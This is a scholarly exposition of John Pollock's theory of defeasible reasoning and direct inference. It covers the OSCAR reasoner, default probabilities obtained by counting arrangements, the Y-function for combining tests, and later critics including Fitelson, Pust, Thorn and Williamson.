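Given enough time, a program for first-order logic can list all the valid conclusions without listing any invalid ones. No program can do the same for warranted conclusions. Suppose OSCAR has a defeasible reason for P. P is not warranted if its denial is a theorem of logic, so to list P without risking error, OSCAR would first have to establish that the denial is not a theorem. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this in every case. The program may therefore wait forever for an answer, and it will sometimes be wrong if it doesn't wait. David Israel and Raymond Reiter noticed this problem in 1980, and Pollock gave a formal proof in *How to reason defeasibly* (1992).

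According to Pollock, all other defeasible reasoners avoided the problem by using languages so simple that a program can always decide whether a formula is a theorem. He kept first-order logic and set a weaker requirement for OSCAR. If a proposition it is investigating is warranted, the program must eventually reach a stage from which the proposition stays justified, and if the proposition is not warranted, a stage from which it stays unjustified. OSCAR may change its conclusion many times before then, and it cannot in general determine when it has made the last change.

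The program must also keep reasoning from conclusions that are currently defeated. Two long arguments might each end by defeating the other's first step. If OSCAR finished one and then abandoned the other, it would accept whichever it finished first, although the two should defeat each other.

When OSCAR has to act, it uses the conclusions that are undefeated at that moment. Pollock calls such conclusions "innocent until proven guilty". Like people, OSCAR will sometimes act in ways that more reasoning would have prevented. However, Pollock's guarantee sets no time limit, so the program could remain wrong about an urgent question until the answer no longer matters.

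### What later systems kept

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published an abstract theory of argumentation based only on which arguments defeat which, regardless of their content. It became the usual framework for later work. Pollock never used it, but Prakken and Horty report that his 1987 definition is equivalent to Dung's "grounded" semantics if no argument is self-defeating, and that his 1994 definition is equivalent to Dung's "preferred" semantics. Later researchers also label arguments "in", "out" or "undecided", much as Pollock labeled nodes. *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation* (Riveret, Baroni and colleagues, 2017) attaches probabilities to such labels.

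Prakken's ASPIC framework keeps Pollock's combination of deductive and defeasible rules, along with his rebutting and undercutting defeaters. It adds attacks on premises, which Pollock left out because he was interested in what follows from premises we already accept. Nobody adopted Pollock's method of reasoning from temporary suppositions, and he stopped using it himself.

Another group of researchers uses no defeasible rules and treats every dispute as ordinary deduction from premises that contradict one another. Prakken and Horty think this is unnatural. Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. These premises can all be true, so someone can resist either conclusion about Nixon without rejecting any of them.

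## Default values for unknown probabilities, 2006 to 2011

If Boris tests positive on two tests that support different probabilities of disease, the doctor cannot use direct inference to work out how likely he is to have it. In his 1990 book, Pollock concluded that the two inferences defeat each other. In *Probable Probabilities*, he admitted that such conflicts are too common for direct inference to be of much use by itself. He spent his last years on a more general method, which gives default values to a wide range of unknown probabilities. The main published account of this method, *Reasoning defeasibly about probabilities* (Pollock 2011), appeared after his death.

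### What the known probabilities leave open

If P has a probability of 0.7 and Q has a probability of 0.6, the probability calculus implies only that "P and Q" has a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. The two must overlap by at least 0.3 because their probabilities add up to 1.3, and the overlap cannot exceed the smaller probability. The probability of "P or Q" could be anything from 0.7 to 1.

The number of unknown probabilities grows quickly as we add propositions. To fix the probability of every combination of n propositions, we need a probability for each of the 2ⁿ ways they could be true or false together. For 300 propositions this is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of particles in the universe. Pollock (2009), in *Probabilities for AI*, points out that Bayesian networks do not solve this problem. They save space by storing only the probabilities that we cannot work out by assuming independence,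 but whoever builds the network must already know which propositions are independent.

One of his test problems for planning programs shows how easily such numbers arise. A table holds 300 numbered blocks, half of them greasy. Pushing a block's button costs two dollars and makes a robot arm try to remove that block. Each block removed earns 100 dollars. The arm always succeeds with a clean block but has only a 1 percent chance with a greasy one. Most people quickly see that they should push each button once, taking for granted that the other blocks on the table make no difference. A program that needs a complete set of probabilities must have separate figures for each of the 2³⁰⁰ collections of blocks that might still be on the table. Pollock reports that most of the planning programs he surveyed could not even encode the problem.

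In practice, people fill such gaps by assuming independence. In another of Pollock's examples, 33 percent of a certain make of car come from one plant, and 85 percent have power locks. A car from that plant with power locks has a 30 percent chance of a defective lock, and any other car has a 1 percent chance. If the plant and the type of lock are independent, 28 percent of the cars have both features, and about 9 percent of all the cars have defective locks. Without that assumption, the share with both features could range from 18 to 33 percent, and the defect rate from about 6 to 11 percent. Pollock observes that people usually make this assumption apologetically. He wanted to justify it and to say when it should be given up.

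### Counting arrangements

Pollock introduces his method with a set of ten million objects. Someone is going to select a subset, and we have to guess its size, which could be anything from zero to ten million. About 99 percent of all the subsets have between 4,996,000 and 5,004,000 members, so Pollock says we will almost certainly be right if we answer "approximately 5,000,000".

The same kind of count can narrow the range from 0.3 to 0.6. Suppose a set has 100 members, of which 70 are A and 60 are B, and let k be the number that are both. The members then fall into four groups:

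| | B | not B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | k | 70 − k |
| **not A** | 60 − k | k − 30 |

The number of ways to sort 100 members into groups of these sizes is

100! / (k! × (70 − k)! × (60 − k)! × (k − 30)!),

where 100! stands for 100 × 99 × 98 and so on down to 1. If we increase k by one, the groups "both" and "neither" each gain a member and the other two groups each lose one. This multiplies the number of arrangements by

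(70 − k)(60 − k) / ((k + 1)(k − 29)).

The factor is above 1 when k is below 42, and below 1 when k is 42 or more. So 42 is the most common number of members in both groups, with about 150 times as many arrangements as 35. The most common proportion is therefore 0.42, which is 0.7 × 0.6.

The peak becomes sharper as the set grows. If 7,000 of 10,000 members are A and 6,000 are B, then between 41.5 and 42.5 percent of the members are both A and B in over 97 percent of the arrangements.

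Pollock proved a general theorem of this kind. We start with a large set U, some subsets of it, and a finite list of linear constraints. Each constraint either fixes a proportion, such as "70 percent of the Cs are A", or relates several proportions by a linear equation. For any proportion we want to know, there is a number r such that nearly all the arrangements satisfying the constraints give a value close to r. We can make both the margin around r and the share of exceptions as small as we like by making U large enough.

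The 2011 article requires only that the constraints be consistent with the probability calculus. This requirement is slightly too weak. A proportion of 1/√2 is consistent with the calculus, but no finite set can have it, so there are no arrangements to count. In *Probable Probabilities*, Pollock avoids the problem by requiring the number of suitable arrangements to grow without limit as U grows.

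He then derives a default value from the count in the same way that he derived nonclassical direct inference from the principle of agreement. In an infinite set, the proportion of arrangements within any given margin of r is exactly 1. The statistical syllogism then gives a defeasible reason to believe that the unknown probability is r.

Pollock calls r the expectable value of the unknown probability. He spent six months finding and proving by hand the formula that applies to Boris's two tests. He then wrote a program that turns a list of constraints into equations and solves them. The program proved the same formula in seconds.

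### Independence by default

The count with 70 As and 60 Bs is a case of Pollock's default rule for independence. If prob(A/C) = r and prob(B/C) = s, then the expectable value of prob(A and B/C) is r × s. We may therefore assume that two properties are independent until we learn something that defeats the assumption.

This rule is nearly the same as nonclassical direct inference, by which we expected the accident rate of 0.07 among young male drivers in Maryland to hold for those with a girlfriend named Martha. By the probability calculus,

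prob(A and C/B) = prob(C/B) × prob(A/B and C).

Independence means that the left side equals prob(C/B) × prob(A/B). If prob(C/B) is above 0, this is true exactly when prob(A/B and C) = prob(A/B). Suppose one driver in a thousand has a girlfriend named Martha. If accidents are independent of her name, 7 drivers in 100,000 have both such a girlfriend and an accident. Since 100 in 100,000 have such a girlfriend, their accident rate is again 0.07. Pollock had found that many people accept the independence assumption but are reluctant to accept direct inference. The two are equivalent when prob(C/B) is above 0, so in those cases people have to accept both or reject both.

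### Fish and gray buildings

Because the two rules are equivalent, a statistic for a narrower property can defeat independence just as it defeats direct inference. Suppose we know the rates of A and B among Cs, and we also know that A has a different rate among Ds, where every D is a C and everything that is both B and C is a D. We should then use the rate of A among Ds, rather than its rate among Cs, to calculate the proportion of Cs that are both A and B.

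In Pollock's example, 15 percent of vertebrates are more than a year old and 80 percent are fish. If these two properties were independent, 12 percent of vertebrates would be fish more than a year old. But he also supposes that 20 percent of aquatic animals are more than a year old. Since all fish are aquatic, he replaces 0.15 with 0.2 and concludes that the proportion is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

This cannot be right, because if only 15 percent of vertebrates are more than a year old, 16 percent cannot be fish more than a year old. The premises are inconsistent. The rule requires D to be a kind of vertebrate, so we have to read "aquatic animal" as "aquatic vertebrate". Aquatic vertebrates include all the fish, so they make up at least 80 percent of vertebrates. If 20 percent of them are more than a year old, so are at least 16 percent of all vertebrates. Changing the rate for aquatic vertebrates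 to 10 percent makes the premises consistent, and the default is then 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 instead of 0.12. The 2011 article omits the example.

Another exception arises when two assumptions of independence conflict. Pollock imagines a community whose building code allows only commercial buildings to be gray or to have more than one story. Suppose 40 percent of the buildings are commercial, 10 percent are gray and 20 percent have more than one story. If color and height are independent among all the buildings, 2 percent are gray and have more than one story. But it seems just as reasonable to assume that color and height are independent among the commercial buildings. A quarter of those are gray and half have more than one story, so an eighth of them are both, which is 5 percent of all the buildings rather than 2.

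The right figure is 5 percent, because nearly all the arrangements that obey the code have about 5 percent of the buildings both gray and tall. In general, if all the Cs that are A or B are also D, and prob(D/C) = g, then the expectable value of prob(A and B/C) is rs/g. This default is based on the code as well as the two rates, so it defeats the figure of 2 percent. Pollock calls this overlap defeat.

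Pollock says this defeater applies only if we know of a particular property D that we have not simply constructed from A and B. Otherwise it might seem to defeat every assumption of independence, because all the As and Bs have the property "A or B". If we know the rate of "A or B", we don't need a default, because we can calculate the rate of "A and B". For example, if 25 percent of the buildings are gray or tall, then 10 + 20 − 25 = 5 percent are both.

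Overlap also affects direct inference. Since 10 percent of all the buildings are gray, direct inference suggests that 10 percent of the tall ones are. But all the tall buildings are commercial, and 25 percent of commercial buildings are gray, so 25 percent is the better default. More generally, suppose that everything that is both A and B is also D, and so is everything that is both B and C. If prob(A/B) = r and prob(D/B) = g, then the expectable value of prob(A/B and C) is r/g.

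*Probable Probabilities* appears to contain a misprint here, because it gives this as the value of prob(B/C and D). If B is being a building in the community, C is being tall and D is being commercial, that would be the probability that something tall and commercial is a building in the community. The rate of gray buildings is irrelevant to that probability. Pollock had stated the principle correctly, using different letters, in a longer 2007 version of the paper, and he stated it correctly again in 2009. The 2011 article does not discuss overlap.

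### Combining two tests

In Boris's case, the rate of the disease is a = 0.6 among patients with his symptoms, r = 0.7 among those who test positive on the first test, and s = 0.75 among those who test positive on the second. Pollock's default for a patient who tests positive on both is

Y(r, s : a) = rs(1 − a) / (a(1 − r − s) + rs).

The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds. The odds of a proposition are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.6 means odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to 1. By subtracting the formula from 1, we get

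1 − Y = a(1 − r)(1 − s) / (a(1 − r − s) + rs).

When we divide Y by 1 − Y, the denominators cancel:

odds of Y = (odds of r × odds of s) / odds of a.

Each positive test therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The first test alone raises the odds from 1.5 to about 2.33, a factor of 14/9, and the second alone raises them from 1.5 to 3, a factor of 2. Together the tests raise the odds to 1.5 × 14/9 × 2, or about 4.67 to 1, a probability of about 0.824.

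Pollock's papers give 0.875 for this example, and the 2011 article repeats the figure. This is an arithmetic error, because the formula gives 0.875 only when the base rate a is 0.5. The correct value is 0.824, so the chance that Boris does not have the disease is 17.6 percent rather than 12.5 percent. Both values are above 0.75, as Pollock expected.

The order in which we combine the evidence doesn't matter, so we can extend the formula to any number of tests. If the base rate is 0.3 and three tests separately give probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, the combined probability is about 0.98.

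The formula is exactly right if the two test results are independent both among patients who have the disease and among patients who do not. Pollock calls this Y-independence, and he can justify assuming it with his default rule for independence.

Y-independence usually conflicts with plain independence. Pollock explains why with an example of two sensors that detect the same event. Suppose a gas leak is present in 100 of every 1,000 inspections, and each sensor goes off in 90 percent of the inspections with a leak and 10 percent of those without one. Each sensor then goes off 180 times, and there is a leak in 90 of those cases. If Y-independence holds, both sensors go off in 81 of the inspections with a leak and 9 of the others. So when one sensor goes off, the other does too in half of the cases, while plain independence would require 18 percent. The rate is higher because the first signal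 makes a leak more likely, and a leak makes the second signal more likely. Pollock prefers Y-independence in such cases because it takes account of how each sensor relates to the leak. When both go off, there is a leak in 81 of 90 cases, or 90 percent, which agrees with his formula.

But the same three rates are compatible with a much lower figure. Suppose cooking fumes cause all the false alarms and always set off both sensors together. Each sensor still goes off in 90 inspections without a leak, but now in the same 90. When both go off, there is a leak in only 81 of 171 cases, or about 47 percent, so the second signal slightly lowers the probability of a leak. Pollock's default is defeasible, so a reasoner who learns about the fumes can withdraw it. But an engineer would want to know what causes the false alarms before relying on a figure of 90 percent.

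### When the base rate is unknown

The Y-function requires the base rate. When we do not know it, using 0.5 may seem natural, since Pollock's indifference rule makes 0.5 the default for any probability about which we know nothing. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern pointed out to Pollock that, with a base rate of 0.5, the formula is equivalent to Arthur Dempster's rule for combining evidence, which Glenn Shafer built into his theory of belief functions in 1976.

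Pollock objected that ignoring the base rate can give the wrong answer. Suppose a disease has a base rate of 10 percent, and each of two positive tests on its own raises the probability to 40 percent. With the correct base rate, the formula gives 80 percent for both tests together. With a base rate of 50 percent, it gives about 31 percent, because each positive test then lowers the probability from 50 to 40 percent and so counts as evidence against the disease.

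The example shows that we should use the base rate when we know it. Pollock also thought that 0.5 was the wrong default when the base rate is unknown, because the two test results are evidence about it. If the disease is common among people who test positive, nearly all the arrangements that fit this fact also make it somewhat more common in the whole population. He therefore defined another function, Y₀, which first works out the expectable base rate from r and s and then applies the Y-function. Y₀ has no simple formula, but a computer can find its values.

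The late letter from the post office shows how much a default can change as we learn base rates. There, 98 percent of first-class letters arrived the next day, and we wanted to infer from a letter's being late that it was not first class. Pollock gives defaults for this kind of reversed inference too. If prob(A/B) = r and we know neither base rate, the expectable probability that something is not B, given that it is not A, is

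rʳ / (rʳ + (1 − r)ʳ).

His formulas give these results for the letter:

| What we know besides the 98 percent | Probability that a late letter is not first class |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | about 0.98 |
| 99 percent of all letters are first class | about 0.20 |
| 99 percent are first class, and 97.02 percent of all letters arrive the next day | about 0.34 |

The probability calculus determines the last figure, so it is not a default. Someone who used these values instead of Pollock's 1990 rule would correctly stop believing that the letter was not first class once she learned how many letters are first class. But her first figure was far from the truth, and she had no warning of this. The count rested on a tacit assumption that only about 36 percent of letters were first class, because most arrangements that fit the 98 percent have about that share.

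### Equal weight for every subset

All these results depend on giving every subset the same weight, which amounts to tossing a fair coin for each member of the set to decide whether it belongs to the subset. We could instead give equal weight to each possible size, and divide that weight equally among the subsets of that size. The probability that a subset of the ten million objects has about five million members, to the same accuracy as before, would then be less than one in a thousand.

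When critics said his proofs hid an assumption about uniform distributions, Pollock suspected them of confusing generic probabilities with probability distributions over random variables. But this does not explain why equal weights should be the right guide to an unknown probability.

Carnap had faced the same choice. His logical probabilities required a measure over all the complete descriptions of a world, each of which specifies the properties of every individual. The simplest measure gives every description equal weight. Carnap rejected it in 1950 because it makes learning from experience impossible. Suppose each of 100 marbles is either red or not, and the first 99 turn out to be red. Two descriptions fit what we have seen, one in which the last marble is red and one in which it isn't, so the probability that it is red is still one half. Carnap preferred to give equal weight to each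 possible number of red marbles, which makes that probability 100/101.

One of the formulas in the 2011 article has a similar consequence. Suppose 90 percent of male patients recover when they take a new drug, half of all the patients are men, and we have no figure for women or for patients in general. By Pollock's formula, the expectable recovery rate for all patients is

0.5 × (1 − (1 − 2 × 0.9) × 0.5) = 0.7.

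Half of the patients are men, and 90 percent of the men recover, so an overall recovery rate of 70 percent means that 50 percent of the women recover. We would have used the same default for women before anyone tried the drug, and what we have learned about the men has not changed it.

Pollock replied that his defaults, unlike Carnap's probabilities, start from values that we discover by observation. This gives him a partial answer to the problem about learning. On his theory, we learn from experience through statistical induction, and counting only supplies the probabilities that induction leaves unknown. A doctor could treat the men as a sample of patients and infer by induction that about 90 percent of all patients recover. She could then use direct inference to expect the same rate among women. This is surely the more sensible conclusion, but Pollock needs a reason to prefer it to the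 count. He normally prefers the inference that uses more information, but this does not clearly favor induction here, because the count uses both the rate for men and the share of patients who are men.

Pollock also thought that his inferences, unlike Carnap's, needed no ad hoc postulates, since they came directly from theorems about counting. This is less convincing, because Carnap also had theorems about his measures, and his difficulty was choosing which measure to use. Pollock makes a similar choice when he treats all subsets alike and then applies the statistical syllogism to the result.

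In 1996 the computer scientists Fahiem Bacchus, Adam Grove, Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller published a method closer to Pollock's, called "random worlds". They consider all the ways of assigning properties and relations to N individuals that fit what a person knows, and give each of these worlds equal weight. Her degree of belief in a statement is the proportion of these worlds in which it is true, as N grows without limit. If she knows only that 90 percent of birds fly and that Tweety is a bird, her degree of belief that Tweety flies is 0.9.

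The random-worlds method gives a degree of belief about Tweety directly. Pollock's count gives a default value for an objective probability, which later statistics may show to be wrong, and he needs direct inference to apply it to an individual. When new information arrives, the random-worlds method has us discard the worlds that no longer fit and count again, whereas Pollock keeps the old inference and looks for a defeater. Random worlds also have equal weight, so under that method too, we learn nothing about the last marble from seeing 99 red ones, unless we know something about the marbles as a whole.

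In a footnote, Pollock remarked that under very restrictive assumptions, the theory of Bacchus and his colleagues gives the Y-function for a base rate of 0.5 but not for other base rates. This may depend on what we assume the person knows. If she also knows the base rate, the worlds that fit it are the same arrangements Pollock counts, so the two methods should agree for simple properties like having a disease.

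Pollock also considered an objection that does not depend on how we weight the subsets. His defaults are right with probability 1, but they can still have infinitely many exceptions. The cases that interest us are unusually orderly, so they might all be among those exceptions. He replied that, if we know nothing more about the structure of these cases, the probability that all of them are exceptions is 0. This reply is insufficient because the defaults would be unreliable even if only half of the cases that interest us were exceptions.

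Pollock's other reply is better. One default often predicts the exceptions to another. For example, direct inference from a single test gives the wrong probability for Boris, but the Y-function predicts this error and supplies a different value. Pollock admitted that some exceptions would remain, because no default can predict a basic statistical law of nature that nobody has discovered yet. Suppose that, by such a law, carriers of a certain gene variant recover less often than other patients. Until someone collects statistics on the carriers, his method will give them the same recovery rate as everyone else.

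## Objections to Pollock's direct inference since 1990

Pollock's theory of direct inference had critics before his 1990 book. Leeds, Pollock and Kyburg debated the role of frequencies in *A problem about frequencies in direct inference* (1985), and Leeds returned to Pollock's system in a 1994 note. Later critics have mostly used examples in which a reasoner who follows Pollock's rules seems to ignore or misuse something they know.

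### A positive test and a healthy patient

In 2010 the philosopher Branden Fitelson raised a problem for the statistical syllogism, from which Pollock derives direct inference. A disease affects one in every 10,000 American men aged 35. A test for it errs once in a thousand times, both among men who have the disease and among men who don't. Jim, who is 35, tests positive. If ten million such men took the test, we would expect these results:

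| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 999 | 1 |
| Do not have it | 9,999 | 9,989,001 |

Of the 10,998 men who test positive, 9,999 (about 91 percent) are healthy, so the statistical syllogism seems to make Jim's positive result a strong reason to believe that he does not have the disease. If the disease affected only one man in a million, 99.9 percent of the men who test positive would be healthy. Fitelson found this counterintuitive, because a positive result from a reliable test is evidence *for* the disease.

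He also suggested a version with syphilis. Only people with syphilis develop paresis, a disease of the brain, but most people with syphilis never do. By the same rule, having syphilis would be a strong reason to believe that a person will not develop paresis.

Carnap had distinguished two senses in which evidence can support a claim. The claim can be highly probable given the evidence, or the evidence can make it more probable than it was before. After Jim's test, he is still very probably healthy, but the probability has fallen from 99.99 to 91 percent. Many Bayesians hold that evidence cannot be a reason to believe a claim if it lowers the claim's probability.

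The best reply is that Pollock's rule concerns what to believe given everything we know, rather than whether one piece of evidence supports or counts against a conclusion. Before the test, Jim's doctor could infer from the rate of 99.99 percent that he was healthy. The positive result gives her a subproperty defeater for that inference, because a smaller proportion of the men who test positive are healthy. She can still infer that he is healthy from the 91 percent rate among those men, but this is a weaker reason. Jim's result therefore weakens her justification, as the review weakened the justification of the reader of the topology textbook.

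If we tried to satisfy Fitelson by counting G as a reason to believe F only when G raises the probability of F, the defeater would block the doctor's first inference and she could not make the second. She would then have no reason to believe that Jim is healthy, although ten out of eleven men in his position are.

The doctor can sensibly tell Jim that the disease is so rare that even most men who test positive do not have it. It would still be absurd to tell him that he is probably healthy *because* his test was positive, but that explanation gives only half of the rule's premise and leaves out the statistic.

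Fitelson's example does show that the statistical syllogism cannot measure how much a piece of evidence contributes, though Pollock's later formula for combining tests can. Jim's positive result multiplies the odds that he has the disease by 999. A second positive result, from a test whose errors are independent of the first test's, would multiply the odds by 999 again and bring the probability of disease to about 99 percent.

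### Sleeping Beauty at the cinema

In 2008 the members of Pollock's OSCAR seminar applied direct inference to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The question is how probable she should think it is, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads. "Halfers" answer 1/2, while "thirders" answer 1/3 because over many such experiments a third of the awakenings follow heads.

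Pollock's group argued that Sleeping Beauty should assign heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes. On Sunday, she knows only that the toss belongs to an experiment of this kind, for which the probability of heads is 1/2. When she wakes, she also knows that she is awake now and remembers no earlier awakening. The group put the probability of heads given this narrower property at 1/3, and the narrower property defeats the inference to 1/2.

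Joel Pust objected in 2011 that the figure of 1/3 describes a relation among three things: a time, an experiment and a toss. Beauty also knows that the toss belongs to the experiment. This relation involves only two things and gives a probability of 1/2. Pust thought the preference for narrower properties applies only to properties that relate the same number of things, or have the same "arity". On his view, the two inferences defeat each other and Beauty can't draw either conclusion.

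Thorn defended Pollock's group in *Undercutting defeat via reference properties of differing arity* with the example of a cinema that shows two films on the same day, a comedy and a documentary. Ninety people see the comedy and ten see the documentary. Pat saw one of the films, and we know nothing about Pat's taste. Half of the films are documentaries, but only a tenth of the pairs of a film and a person who saw it involve the documentary. The probability we assign to Pat having seen the documentary should clearly be 1/10. On Pust's view, we could not prefer 1/10 to 1/2, because 1/10 is a proportion of pairs and 1/2 is a proportion of single films.

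Thorn is right about arity. He also points out that Pollock's 1990 principles already imply a preference for the stronger property whatever its arity, though Pollock did not discuss this. But the cinema example does not settle the Sleeping Beauty problem. Pat is one of a hundred people, whereas Beauty wakes on both days if the coin lands tails. A halfer can accept Thorn's rule and still deny that Beauty should count her awakenings as if they were different people.

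Horgan (2019), in *Direct Inference, Reichenbach's Principle, and the Sleeping Beauty Problem*, defended the group's argument against two objections. Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, considered Michael Titelbaum's variant, in which the experimenters also toss a coin on Tuesday, with no effect on Beauty. "Double halfers" give 1/2 to heads on Monday's toss, both when Beauty wakes and after she learns that it is Monday. Suppose that on waking they divide the other half equally between the two awakenings that follow tails. The probability that today's toss lands heads is then 1/2 plus half of 1/4, or 5/8, although every toss is fair. A thirder gets 1/3 plus half of 1/3, which is 1/2. Ackermans argues that double halfers have to allow direct inference from Beauty's evidence for Monday's toss but forbid it for today's.

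### An urn with too many white balls

In *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, Thorn criticized Pollock's rules, along with those of Kyburg and Bacchus. His main example is about urns made by the ACME company. Of all the balls in ACME urns, 51 percent are red. Ball b is in one of these urns, which holds exactly 100 balls. If we know nothing else, we should assign a probability of 0.51 to b being red.

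We then look into b's urn under a light that shows only which balls are white, and we count 49. At most 51 of the balls can be red, and only if every non-white ball is red. A probability of 0.51 for b is therefore too high. But Pollock's rule of subproperty defeat requires a different rate for the narrower property, and we know only that this rate is no higher than 0.51. It could be 0.51, so nothing defeats the original inference. Kyburg's rule has the same result, because the interval from 0 to 0.51 contains 0.51.

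Thorn proposed a new defeater. The inference from the 51 percent fails if we know more about how common red is in b's urn than we would know about an arbitrary set of 100 ACME balls. We do know more, because nearly half of all sets of 100 would have more than 51 red balls, and we know that b's urn does not. The class that contains only Flint does not trigger this defeater. We know that the rate of fleas in it is either 0 or 1, but we know the same about any other class with a single dog in it.

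Pollock's last papers suggest a reply. If we know nothing about white balls in ACME urns generally, his method of counting arrangements implies that half of the non-red balls are white, which is 24.5 percent of all the balls. Red balls then make up about 68 percent of the non-white balls. Applied to the 51 non-white balls in b's urn, this gives about 34 red balls and a probability of 0.34. This default takes account of the white balls as well as the general rate, so Pollock could prefer it to 0.51. It is more definite than the answer from Thorn's defeater, but it depends on giving every arrangement equal weight. The 1990 rules lack such defaults and do give the wrong answer.

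Thorn added a second defeater for cases in which we know too much about the *rest* of a class. At least 90 percent of birds can fly, and there are at least ten times as many birds as sea tortoises, so at least 9 in 11 creatures that are birds or sea tortoises can fly. Suppose Herman is a sea tortoise and we have no idea whether sea tortoises can fly. We should not conclude from the 9 in 11 rate that Herman probably can. Pollock blocked this inference by saying that "bird or sea tortoise" is not projectible, but Thorn blocks it without using projectibility. If we removed an arbitrary eleventh of these creatures, the rate among the others could be as low as 8 in 10. (Thorn gives 8/11, but only ten elevenths remain.) If we remove the tortoises, however, we know that the rate is at least 9 in 10. All the evidence of flying comes from the birds, and we know nothing about whether the tortoises,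 including Herman, can fly.

### A test in place of projectibility

Thorn also wanted to explain why artificial classes are unfit for direct inference. Suppose Flint is one of 100 dachshunds, 70 of which live to be twelve. The class of "Flint and all the dachshunds that die before twelve" has 30 or 31 members, and at most one of them lives to be twelve. To work out the survival rate in this class, we have to treat Flint separately, since we know all the others die before twelve but don't know whether he does.

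Under Thorn's rule, a statistic is relevant to an individual only if we could calculate it without singling out a narrower class that contains the individual and differs in what we know about it. More exactly, the words we use in the calculation must not be enough to describe a narrower class that we know contains the individual and that triggers one of his two defeaters.

This test works well for the light bulb whose serial number ends in 417. The artificial property H was "does not work, or has a number ending in 417", and only about 2 percent of the bulbs with H work. If we have read the number, we know our bulb belongs to the small group with numbers ending in 417, of which 95 percent work. The calculation singles out this group, so the 2 percent is irrelevant. If we know only our colleague's answer that the bulb is H, we do not know whether it is in that group, so the 2 percent is relevant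 and defeats the original inference. Freitag's account of projectibility, adapted to defeaters, gave the same two results.

Thorn's test also covers a case that Freitag's account did not, the property of being either this theorem or a false one. To calculate how many theorems with this property are true, we have to single out this theorem. But the reader can learn from a survey of other textbooks that 70 percent of theorems that follow an error are true, without mentioning the error in chapter 5. The test therefore excludes the artificial defeater and keeps the good one.

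It cannot replace projectibility everywhere, though. The 32 claims that joined the light bulb to the coin tosses were highly probable, so there is no reason for a theory of direct inference to reject their probabilities. Pollock still needs projectibility for induction and to keep the statistical syllogism from justifying belief in all 32 claims.

Thorn's test would also be hard to run on a computer. Running it requires working out what we would be justified in thinking about the probability of every possible rate in a class, and the test covers every chain of reasoning that could support a statistic. Thorn admits that a reasoner may be unable to establish that a statistic is irrelevant, but thinks it is enough to check that the statistics she uses are relevant.

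Wallmann (2017) argued that both Thorn's solution and Kyburg's lead to unreasonable probabilities when we have a precise figure for a broad class and a vaguer one for a narrower class. He drew on ideas from Thorn and Pollock to propose a Bayesian analysis of the data from the narrowest class. This raises the question of whether Bayesians can use direct inference at all.

### Cheesewright's cough

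Jon Williamson (not Douven's co-author Timothy Williamson) argued in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction* (2022) that standard Bayesians cannot use direct inference to explain induction. He was answering a 2019 book by Gerhard Schurz, who supports Reichenbach's rule of using the narrowest class with reliable statistics.

In Williamson's example, 17 percent of 21-year-olds get a cough in the next year, and 97 percent of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis do. Cheesewright is 21. If we know both rates, the rule seems to give these degrees of belief that he will get a cough:

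| What else we know about Cheesewright | Degree of belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.17 |
| He has tuberculosis | 0.97 |
| He does not have tuberculosis | 0.17 |

On the standard Bayesian view, all three numbers have to come from one probability function, so the first must be an average of the other two, weighted by how probable it is that Cheesewright has tuberculosis. If s is that probability, then

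0.17 = 0.97s + 0.17(1 − s).

This is true only if s is 0. We would have to be certain that he does not have tuberculosis, although nothing we know rules it out.

The third number is the obvious one to give up. Suppose one 21-year-old in a hundred has tuberculosis. Of 10,000 people aged 21, 1,700 get a cough, including 97 of the 100 with tuberculosis. The other 1,603 are among the 9,900 people without tuberculosis, a rate of about 16.2 percent. If the third number is 0.162 and s is 1 percent, which is itself the result of a direct inference, the average is 0.17, as it should be.

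Williamson thought this solution left direct inference vulnerable to a "mischief maker", who truthfully tells us that certain features make a cough more likely and that Cheesewright doesn't have all of them. By the same reasoning as before, our degree of belief must fall below 0.17, even if we don't know what the features are. Since there are always such features, anyone could undermine any direct inference this way.

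Schurz replied in 2023 that the mere existence of such features should not count as a defeater. We know equally well that some features make a cough *less* likely and that Cheesewright lacks some of those too, so the same argument would also raise the figure above 0.17. This seems right, because the mischief maker could have said the same thing about almost any 21-year-old, including those who will get a cough. We knew it before he spoke, so hearing it should not change our degree of belief.

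Pollock's rules deal with both parts of the example. His singular probabilities obey the probability calculus, so Williamson's equation applies to them too. But Pollock treats 0.17 for a person without tuberculosis as only a default. If some 21-year-olds have tuberculosis, the calculus implies that the true rate is lower, which rebuts the default. The mischief maker mentions no property with a known rate, so he gives us no subproperty defeater.

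### Rain and an unrelated illness

Many Bayesians prefer David Lewis's Principal Principle (1980), which starts from the chance of a particular event instead of a frequency in a class. If we know that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7, we should believe to degree 0.7 that it will rain, as long as the rest of our evidence is "admissible". Lewis counted facts about the past and present as admissible but did not settle what else is. A trustworthy message from the future saying that it stayed dry would be inadmissible. Bayesians who use the principle avoid choosing a class, but they need an account of admissible evidence, just as Pollock needs an account of defeaters.

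Williamson argues that this principle clashes with standard Bayesianism too, using an example from his work with Christian Wallmann. The chance of rain in a Welsh village tomorrow is 0.7. On weak evidence, we believe to degree 0.3 that Fred's cancer will return. We then learn that either both will happen or neither will. Since the chance of rain is much better evidence than what we know about Fred, Williamson thinks we should at least be allowed to keep our degree of belief in rain above one half.

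The probability calculus does not allow this. Let q be the probability that it rains and Fred's cancer returns. Then the probability of rain alone is 0.7 − q, the probability of the cancer alone is 0.3 − q, and the probability of neither is q. Since both and neither are equally probable, learning that either both or neither will happen makes the probability of rain exactly 0.5.

Schurz objects that the new information is inadmissible because it is partly about tomorrow. He is right, but Williamson does not use the Principal Principle for that last step and claims only that a value above 0.5 is reasonable.

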